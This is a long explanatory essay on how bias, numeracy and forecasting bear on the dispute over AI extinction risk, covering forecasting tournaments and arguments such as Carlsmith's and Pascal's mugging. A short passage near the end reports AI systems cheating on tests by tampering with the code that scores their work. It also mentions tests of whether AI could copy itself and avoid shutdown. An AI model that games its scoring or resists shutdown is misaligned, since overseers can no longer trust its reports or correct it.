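People have good reason to check a result that surprises them and much less reason to check one they expected. Numerate people will find the correct answer if they check, so they will do well when the quick answer conflicts with their politics and badly when it agrees. Kahan attributed this pattern to identity protection. People who can't do the calculation will gain little from checking.

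Some results with the skin cream suggest that expectations alone can have this effect. In the first of Gustafsson's experiments, people with high authoritarianism scores were right 68 per cent of the time when the cream helped and only 36 per cent when it made rashes worse. They probably had no political stake in a rash cream and just expected a treatment to work. The difference did not appear in the second experiment, though Gustafsson and colleagues mention similar findings by others.

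They also argue that motivated reasoning may have shaped people's expectations before the experiment, for instance through the news sources they chose. That is possible, but people also get their expectations from parents, teachers and local experience. An experiment that begins when the participant sees the table can't show which of these was responsible.

To separate the two explanations, researchers have to measure expectations and loyalties separately or, better, control them. Stagnaro and colleagues measured both. People did 6.1 percentage points better when the correct answer matched what they already believed about the topic. Accounting for this reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 points to 8.1, although part of the remaining effect may come from beliefs that the few survey questions missed. Numeracy changed neither the effect of prior beliefs nor the effect of identity.

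A stronger design would use an invented policy that nobody has an opinion about. To change what people expect, the experimenters could tell a random half of the participants that most earlier studies had found the policy effective, and tell the other half that most had found it useless. To change what people want without giving them any information, they could separately promise a random half a small bonus if the policy turns out to work, and the other half a bonus if it doesn't. Numerate people should respond more strongly than others to the bonus if Kahan is right about motives, and to the earlier studies if Tappin and colleagues are right.

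Kunda's quiz experiment used this kind of design, since a student can't infer someone's ability from expecting to have him as a partner or an opponent. Such designs are weak because a small bonus is a poor substitute for the respect of one's friends. Telling people that their own party supports the policy would be more realistic, but they might reasonably treat the party's support as evidence that the policy works.

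### Ability, knowledge and partisan feeling

Clever people might still be more partisan in ways that a table of numbers can't show. In *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity*, Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues (2024) looked at how warmly people felt towards groups such as feminists and Christian fundamentalists. They used two large US national surveys, from 2012 and 2016, which included a ten-word vocabulary test as a rough measure of ability. Other people had rated how liberal or conservative each group was.

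In 2012, liberals with low vocabulary scores felt about 12 points colder, on a 100-point scale, towards a group at the conservative extreme than towards one at the liberal extreme. Among liberals with high scores, the difference was 38 points. In 2016, the difference was 30 points for low-scoring liberals and 51 for high-scoring ones. Conservatives showed a weaker pattern in 2012, with a difference of 34 points among low scorers and 44 among high scorers, and no such pattern in 2016.

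Cassario and colleagues suggest that people with higher ability are better at learning which political side each group is on. Someone who doesn't know that Christian fundamentalists tend to vote for conservatives, for example, has no political reason to dislike fundamentalists. If this is right, people with higher ability are more partisan because they know more about who supports whom. The effect may have nothing to do with how fairly they judge evidence, which the surveys did not test.

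Cassario and colleagues also ran a registered report, for which the journal accepted their plan before they had access to the data. In a sample of 3,498 people, they tested whether the same pattern held for cognitive reflection, which puzzles like the bat and ball measure, and found no relationship. Cognitive reflection resembles what Kahan's numeracy test measured, so the result doesn't support his theory, though the study measured dislike of a group, which is different from misreading a table.

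The newest study measures bias in each individual. In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) gave Germans 20 factual claims about climate and energy or about migration and crime, and asked whether each was true. The correct answer suited the left for half of the claims and the right for the other half. For instance, the Arctic's summer ice was about a third larger in 1980 than it is now, which suits the left, and an electric car takes more energy to build than a petrol or diesel car, which suits the right.

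The measure of bias, called b′, compares a person's accuracy on the two halves:

b′ = z(share correct where the right gains) − z(share correct where the left gains)

Here z converts a share into a distance from 50 per cent, measured in standard deviations. Someone who gets eight out of ten correct where the right gains and five out of ten where the left gains has a b′ of 0.84 − 0, or 0.84, which is a bias to the right. Someone who gets seven out of ten correct in both halves has a b′ of zero, and so does someone who gets five out of ten in both. Like Hubeny and colleagues' method, this separates bias from general accuracy.

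In the larger sample (1,359 people), the size of a person's bias was almost uncorrelated with education (0.01). People who did better on a current affairs quiz were slightly more biased (0.15), while those who were better at telling true claims from false ones were slightly less biased (−0.09). Education and political knowledge are different from tested ability, so these results support the experiments on numeracy only indirectly. They are evidence against the idea that better-informed people will be much less partisan about facts.

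Stolp and colleagues also found that the size of a person's bias on climate poorly predicted its size on migration (0.10), although people usually leaned the same way on both. This fits Stanovich and West's suggestion that bias depends more on the belief than on the person. A scientist who is even-handed about energy policy may therefore still be biased about AI.

Their results also bear on identity protection. Researchers can separate values from party better in Germany than in the United States, because Germans with similar values often support different parties. Values accounted for about 44 per cent of the variation in b′, and party added only another 2 per cent. This fits poorly with the idea that people mainly defend their party, though they could still be defending groups formed around shared values. Stolp and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not reveal motives. A left-wing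 reader may know more of the facts that suit the left simply because her newspaper reports them.

### Why the failed replications do not show protection

Most later researchers have not found that numeracy increases political bias, but the evidence doesn't show that numerate people are less biased either. If numeracy protected people from bias, it would help them most with politically unwelcome answers, which bias makes them more likely to get wrong. Stagnaro and colleagues found that it helped equally with welcome and unwelcome answers, so the gap in accuracy between the two was just as large among more numerate people.

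*Motivated reasoning about climate change*, a study of how people judge numerical evidence, reports that more numerate people were less biased overall when the direction of the bias was ignored. But numeracy didn't change how strongly people's attitudes biased their judgments towards their own side. Klaczynski had found the same pattern with verbal ability.

The gun-control results in the survey by Stagnaro and colleagues could be taken as evidence that numeracy protects against political bias. Among the less numerate half of the people who saw that topic, answers were 19 percentage points more accurate when they suited the person's side. Among the more numerate half, the gap was only 2 points. But this difference between the halves could well have arisen by chance. The taxation results leaned the other way, towards a larger bias among the more numerate, and that could also have been chance.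 Someone could support the conclusion they already wanted by citing either topic and ignoring the rest.

The average across all five topics is a better guide, and it gives little reason to treat the intelligence of people who believe in AI risk as either a warning sign of bias or a guarantee of fairness. Applying these results to the people in the AI dispute would also be a large extrapolation. A nine-question numeracy test can't distinguish a good accountant from an outstanding mathematician. Every participant in these experiments also had a table that supported one correct answer, and nobody has such a table for whether AI will destroy humanity.

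## How experts, forecasters and sceptics have judged AI risk so far

Findings about how ability affects political bias may not apply to disagreements about whether AI will destroy humanity. Anyone who misread the skin cream table could be shown the right answer in a minute, while people who disagree about AI may have to wait until 2100 for an answer.

### Whether the laboratory findings carry over

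Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, so any self-deception soon becomes obvious. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, count slow feedback among the main difficulties of forecasting existential risks. Another is choosing which questions to ask. "Will an AI pass this mathematics test by 2025?" can be answered soon but may have little to do with extinction, while the answer to the question that matters, "Will AI wipe out humanity by 2100?", will come too late to be useful.

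Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that most evidence about the most skilled forecasters comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one large competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days. On some questions experts can still beat a simple extrapolation over 25 years, though they do much worse than over two years, and nobody knows how much skill remains over 75 years.

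Without feedback, wishes can more easily influence beliefs on both sides. A forecast for the year 2100 cannot be checked before then, whether it is 50 per cent or 0.001 per cent.

The lack of an agreed answer also limits what researchers can measure. Kahan and his successors could score each reading of a table as right or wrong, and compare the errors that suited a person's side with those that didn't. But if one forecaster puts the risk from AI at 20 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent, at least one of them is far off, and researchers can't tell which, or whether either of them is biased.

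Judging AI risk may require specialist knowledge, such as how companies train their systems, whereas the skin cream table requires only arithmetic. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Sceptics might worry more if they knew more. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and people who find the first argument implausible tend to stop reading, as in the filtering that Philip Trammell described. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to teach the main ideas to a random half of a group of experts and see whether that half became more worried.

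Prominent computer scientists disagree about the risk despite their knowledge of the field. The same survey cites Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

Finally, Kahan randomly assigned which table each participant saw, but nobody randomly assigns people to read about superintelligence, move to the Bay Area or work at a safety institute. Worried and unworried people may therefore have differed before either group heard an argument about AI risk.

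For these reasons, a finding about gun control can't show how biased anyone is about AI. The laboratory result most likely to carry over is that bias seems to depend more on the belief than on the person, which is a reason to study beliefs about AI directly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has tried to do so.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

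From June to October 2022, the institute ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or other dangers to humanity. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. They answered questions about events in the next few years and the fate of humanity by 2100, explained their reasoning, and tried to change one another's minds.

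The institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations. Since it couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, it also paid people for predicting what other participants would say, which can be scored at once. This method is called reciprocal scoring. In theory, if two teams of good forecasters have to guess each other's median answer, and each expects the other to try honestly to find the truth, their best strategy is to look for the truth themselves. But the method also rewards people for knowing the conventional opinion, so a forecaster who spots a mistake that everyone else is making earns more by predicting that mistake than by correcting it.

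The medians were far apart. The table combines the overall figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) with the AI figures from Rosenberg and colleagues. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Chance by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
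| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

AI experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Experts and superforecasters disagreed least about nuclear war.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially shifted the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had a financial incentive to share their best arguments. They find this puzzling if participants were patiently weighing evidence by the rules of probability, but less so if people were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely as the risk of an embarrassing correction fell. In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts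 about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

This is the closest thing to direct evidence of bias among people worried about AI, but it also has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will be harmless until it far exceeds human ability, and very dangerous afterwards, should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating how many others agree is harder to explain without bias. It suggests that the worried people had spent much of their time with others who shared their fears, which fits Sempere's account of the Bay Area.

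The lack of movement doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly either. People who start far apart can learn the same thing from the same evidence and stay far apart, like Anna and Ben with their study of gun bans. If both groups accepted evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, an expert at 3 per cent would rise to 5.8 per cent and a superforecaster at 0.38 per cent would rise only to 0.76 per cent. But the tournament's participants barely moved, so most of them evidently heard little from the other side that they counted as new evidence.

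People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This counts against the idea that worry about AI is a peculiar attachment to one story. A programmer who wanted his profession to be the most important in history would have no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger of engineered diseases. A general tendency to expect disaster would explain the pattern better, and so would belonging to a community that worries about all these dangers.

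### How far to trust the tournament's figures

About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report that readers of the institute's announcement quoted. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. The experts chose to take part, so their median of 3 per cent may be higher than a random sample of AI researchers would have given.

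Those who stayed to the end may have been even less typical. One reader noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. He suggested that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers are probably more open than most to unusual ideas. He proposed giving everyone a personality test. He also proposed recruiting university staff from unrelated subjects for comparison, since they would have to give up a similar amount of time.

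Small probabilities are also hard to put into numbers. When the institute separately asked members of the public about extinction, their median estimate was about a million times lower if they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than if they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought that the format would have affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the size of the effect among them is unknown. Even a small fraction of the effect seen in the public would be enough to account for the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters.

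Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. If this skill correlates with accuracy about the world, that is a reason to favour the low estimates. But superforecasters know one another's habits of thought, so they may have predicted one another's answers well because of that familiarity rather than because they are more accurate about the world.

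Others complained that the debate itself was poor. Rosenberg and colleagues quote Scott Alexander's suggestion that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that, after so long among people who took AI seriously, he had forgotten that clever people could think the recent advances were mostly hype, and he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed.

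### Two months of closer argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tested this complaint with a smaller study. It recruited 11 sceptics who in the tournament had put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1 per cent and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters. It also recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and others who knew a lot about the technology. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned group.

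The sceptics read a series of essays on why this might be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Sceptics and concerned participants met in pairs for video calls every two weeks and had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This covered extinction and also a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

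| Median forecast | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. The sceptics may have persuaded some of them, but three of the six said they lowered their forecasts because they now thought governments were more likely to act. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously.

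Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone at the end for the best arguments on each side, the two groups' lists largely matched. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing every human would be very difficult, that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew that the concerned group feared fast progress, reckless companies and the difficulty of giving a machine the right goals. Some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper understanding might take longer to reach.

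The sceptics took the risk seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1 per cent chance of most people dying warranted the same policies as a 25 per cent chance.

The groups also agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought AI was about 90 per cent likely to outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100. The median sceptic saw a 30 per cent chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a collapse in population or well-being. The median concerned participant put the chance at 40 per cent. The groups differed mainly over timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

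Most of the sceptics accepted the outline of the story about powerful machines but expected it to happen several centuries from now. This result fits poorly with Cegłowski's account of the belief as a substitute religion. If only the concerned participants had fallen for a seductive story, the sceptics should have rejected it.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to assumptions that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals caused by the arrival of humans on most continents. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a way of predicting anything. Cegłowski had made the same complaint about long chains of abstract reasoning. A group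 with a good forecasting record therefore agrees with him, though that record doesn't include forecasts of this kind.

### What would change their minds

The study also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups' views closer. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and forecast 33 of them. For each one, people estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the event happened.

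Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the size of a useful question with a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent and sees a 20 per cent chance of some warning sign by 2030. If the sign appears, the estimate rises to 3.37 per cent. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41 per cent. Weighted by their probabilities, the two come back to the starting point:

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 1%

A consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to raise their estimate of a risk on average, though it may move the estimate up or down. By the same rule, someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can give at most a 10 per cent chance to seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1 per cent.

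One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics wanted this kind of demonstration rather than theory. If no such finding came, the concerned participants would be somewhat reassured that AI had progressed for years without it. The answer should narrow the gap between the typical pair of opponents by only about a twentieth, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

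People in both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. This could be a sign of the conformity that Cegłowski and Sempere suspected among believers, although the sceptics showed the same pattern. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants trusted their peers' judgment and would take a change of mind as a sign that important new information had appeared. They have not yet distinguished between the two explanations.

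The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study mentions motivated reasoning as one possible reason why thoughtful people converged so little, alongside explicit arguments and worldviews that are hard to put into words. The study did not test for motivated reasoning, which would have required changing what participants wanted without changing their evidence, as in the designs with small bonuses for an invented policy. The organisers noticed that the sceptics met more of their deadlines and spent longer on each question, which may mean that the groups differed in personality.

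### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, some of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups had expected much less progress on four tests of AI's abilities than actually happened. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

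| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. The people who worried less about AI were therefore also more surprised by its progress, which favours the worried experts. The four questions are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because the same general improvement in language models lay behind all four results. Someone who underestimated it once would probably have done so every time.

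The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, when the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. The experts may therefore have done better on AI because they expected faster technical change in general than the superforecasters did, rather than because they understood AI especially well.

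Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Most of the dramatic events in the questions did not happen, and most quantities changed slowly. Expecting little change is a good habit for most forecasts, although it misled the superforecasters on AI.

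The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range estimates deserved trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. People who thought extinction likely predicted the next three years about as accurately as people who thought it very unlikely. If fear of AI came from a general weakness for bad arguments, one might expect worried people to make worse forecasts on other subjects, but these results give no sign that they forecast either worse or better than others.

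Another batch of questions will resolve in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance, and experts a 9 per cent chance, that Nick Bostrom would declare by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

The institute also announced a panel of experts who would make repeated predictions about the progress of AI.

### Two claims from 2016

Cegłowski's talk contains few predictions with dates, but two of his technical claims can now be compared with what has happened since.

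Maciej Cegłowski wrote on his site Idle Words in 2016 that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". His claim covered only the technology of the time, when no system could carry out a long task on its own and there was little to test. By 2026 researchers could observe AI systems at work and check whether they followed instructions.

Researchers have repeatedly caught AI systems cheating on tests. For example, a system asked to write a program may tamper with the code that scores its work and so get full marks without solving the problem.

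This is relevant to Bostrom's claim that some intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources, are useful for almost any goal. A system can interfere with its own scoring without being given a harmful goal, because interfering is one way to get a high score. Researchers can study this kind of behaviour before superintelligence exists.

Cheating on a test is weaker evidence for the later steps of the argument, because a system can cheat without being cleverer than people or seeking power. It also does not amount to a system copying itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, which the forecasters had asked about in 2023. Cegłowski's complaint therefore still applies to the last part of Bostrom's argument, about a superintelligence.

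He also argued that for an AI to improve itself explosively, it would need some feature that could be optimised repeatedly to make it better at improving itself. Trained AI systems, he said, are opaque, with "no place to recursively tweak" them except by training them again on even more data. He compared this to brain surgery, saying that nobody can find the part of their own brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat until they are the best neurosurgeon who ever lived.

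Companies now use AI for part of the work of building AI. Google said in late 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed. OpenAI has said it aims to build an automated AI researcher.

Both companies are reporting on their own work and have reasons to impress investors. Google's figure also covers all its software, not only AI, and a company whose AI writes much of its code does not necessarily make discoveries faster.

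If AI does come to do much of this research, Cegłowski looked for self-improvement in the wrong place. He pictured a mind operating on itself, and trained networks are still hard to understand and alter from the inside. But an AI system can write the programs and run the experiments that go into its successor. His comparison would then be with a laboratory instead of a brain, and people can improve a laboratory piece by piece. Retraining is still part of the process, but more data is no longer the only change from one system to the next.

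AI can speed up AI research without causing explosive improvement. Suppose a 10 per cent improvement in AI speeds up research enough to yield a further 5 per cent, which yields another 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains shrink each round and approach a total of 20 per cent, unless people supply new ones. If each gain of 10 per cent instead led to another of 12 per cent, every gain would be larger than the last. The share of code that AI writes doesn't show which pattern AI research follows. Gray suggested that a system might double its ability in closer to weeks than years, but so far nobody has shown a feedback loop that can do this without continued human effort.

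### Why rapid progress does not confirm the danger

Sceptics who thought in 2016 or 2022 that AI would advance slowly have mostly been wrong. That doesn't show they were also wrong about extinction, because many of them never based their doubts about it on slow progress. In the 2023 study, sceptics and concerned participants were almost equally sure that very capable AI would arrive by 2100. They disagreed more about whether such systems would develop dangerous goals, whether a hostile AI could kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A gold medal in mathematics is not evidence about any of these questions, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many of AI's abilities would do little to bring the two groups together.

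Progress matters to people whose doubts were about timing. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1 per cent, more than four times what the same people had given without it. The experts' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent. So a superforecaster who now expects such AI to arrive decades earlier has good reason to be more worried than in 2022, but may still think that humanity will very probably survive.

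The record of forecasts is an even poorer guide to motives. A superforecaster who gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning the Olympiad gold may have wanted AI to be overhyped, or may have applied a rule about slow change that had worked on many other questions. An expert's higher estimate of 8.6 per cent may have come from understanding the technology a little better, or from expecting rapid technological progress in general, including cheap hydrogen by 2024.

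## How much belief a long argument or a huge stake can earn

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so people have to judge it by the reasoning behind it. Philosophers and forecasters have proposed several rules for doing this. Some lower the probability of disaster that a frightening argument can justify, and others raise the probability that remains after a reassuring one.

### Multiplying the steps

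Cegłowski and the sceptical forecasters distrusted arguments with many steps. Probability theory has a rule for such arguments, and Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy applied it to AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He wanted to know how likely it was that AI systems would seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true. The rule is to multiply them:

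P(all six) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × … × P(6, given 1 to 5)

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would bring them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
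| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent. He had warned readers that the original figure was unstable. It moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood, and ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent when he tried low and high values for the premises. Because the estimate multiplies the premises' probabilities, even modest changes to them matter. Taking 10 percentage points off each premise gives 1.6 per cent, while adding 10 points to each of the first five and raising the last to 99 per cent gives 12.5 per cent.

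Yudkowsky objects that splitting a claim into many steps can force a low probability estimate, an error he calls the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". One cause is that people estimate the later steps without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose half of a class has studied and will pass all five exams, while the other half hasn't studied and will fail all five. A student picked at random has a 50 per cent chance of passing each exam. Multiplying those figures gives a 3 per cent chance of passing all five, but the true chance is 50 per cent, because anyone who passes the first exam must have studied. Similarly, if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, people would have learned that companies and governments were bad at controlling them, and Carlsmith's fifth premise would look more likely than it does now.

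People also avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never gives a single step more than 80 per cent will give a ten-step argument at most 11 per cent and a twenty-step argument about 1 per cent. If each step deserved 98 per cent, the ten-step argument would deserve 82 per cent. A sceptic who wants a low answer can therefore get one by listing more steps.

Finally, a conclusion can be true even if one of its premises is false. Carlsmith accepts this and would add a percentage point or two to his estimate to account for it. He also tested whether the number of steps had affected his answer by rewriting the argument with three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He didn't think this proved much, since he was already used to thinking about the question in six parts.

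Jeff Kaufman, a blogger whom Yudkowsky had criticised for this fallacy, defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had used it to estimate the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. He replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, as the rule requires, though he agreed that it is hard to imagine several surprising things having already happened. Businesses use the same method to estimate how many people will go through every stage of becoming a customer, and he thought it worked much better than guessing the final figure. But a business can count how many people reach each stage, and nobody has such counts for AI catastrophes.

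*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that people can make the opposite mistake by listing many routes to disaster. Suppose someone thinks of ten ways that AI could kill everyone and gives each a 10 per cent chance. Adding these gives 100 per cent, but if the routes are independent, the correct total is 65 per cent. If each route deserves only 2 per cent, the total falls to 18 per cent. The rule for multiplying steps is sound, but a person can lower the answer by adding steps or raise it by adding routes, without noticing any bias in the individual numbers.

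### Huge stakes and tiny probabilities

If the stakes are large enough, even a tiny probability seems to demand action. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the problem with a story in which a man in a dark alley asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with ten times its contents. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that he will. The man raises his offer to 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal replies that the man is much less likely to keep that promise.

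The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the man has such powers and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, or 10¹⁸:

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days

Pascal finds no mistake in the mugger's calculation and hands over his wallet. If Pascal had named a smaller probability, the mugger could have offered a larger prize.

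In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, Pascal reasons better while he and the mugger are discussing money, because he lowers the probability that the mugger will keep his promise as the promise grows. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise rises, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. Pascal loses his wallet because he then accepts a single probability for every promise, however large.

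Some calculations about existential risk look similar. In a passage that the philosopher David Thorstad criticises on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom puts the expected loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10¹⁶ lives, so reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub uses this kind of reasoning to ask for a pint, appealing to humanity's long-term future instead of magic.

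*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that Pascal's mugging has little to do with AI, because people who warn of disaster give it a far from tiny probability. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is enormous compared with 10⁻¹⁶. But the chance that a particular attempt will prevent the disaster may still be tiny. If the risk is 5 per cent and a donation would reduce it by a billionth of a percentage point, the donor is betting on a minute probability.

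The mugger never gives Pascal a reason to think him more honest. Raising the prize changes only what Pascal would gain if the story were true. Likewise, the number of people who might live in the future can be a reason to investigate a danger, but it is not evidence that the danger exists.

### Pulling a rough estimate towards the prior

Holden Karnofsky proposed a defence against such offers in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 averaging 4.75. The second is the safer choice, because three reviews could easily be a fluke. The website BeerAdvocate handles this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer's total, each at the site's average, which was 3.66. By that rule, the first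 restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

Karnofsky wants donors to treat estimates of how much good a charity does in the same way. They should start from what such work usually achieves, and move towards the new estimate only as far as its reliability justifies. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), then:

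adjusted estimate = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose a donor believes that health programmes save an average of 10 lives per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 10. Someone estimates that a new programme would save 60. If the estimate comes from a careful trial, its error might have a standard deviation of 5:

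w = 100 ÷ (100 + 25) = 0.8, so the adjusted estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50 lives

If it comes from multiplying several guesses, the standard deviation might be 50:

w = 100 ÷ (100 + 2,500) = 0.04, so the adjusted estimate is 10 + 0.04 × 50 = 12 lives

The two estimates give the same figure, and neither is biased, but the second should hardly change the donor's mind.

Karnofsky applies the formula to the mugger by choosing units in which Pascal's ordinary actions have an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the mugger claims a value of X, and the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). For claims above 1, a larger promise lowers the adjusted value, from about 0.1 for a claim of 10 to about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000.

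Rough estimates do more damage when people pick the most impressive one. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains why the option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint, even if none of the estimates is biased. For example, if ten programmes would each save exactly 10 lives, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 50, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 87 lives. A reader who hears only about the most alarming of many risks has the same problem, even if everyone who estimated them was honest.

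The weak point in Karnofsky's defence is his prior. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, commented on the post that a normal distribution is wrong for cases like the mugging. A normal distribution gives almost no probability to extreme values, so by using one Karnofsky assumes that no action could be a trillion times more important than usual. A prior that allows for rare, enormous effects would discount large claims less.

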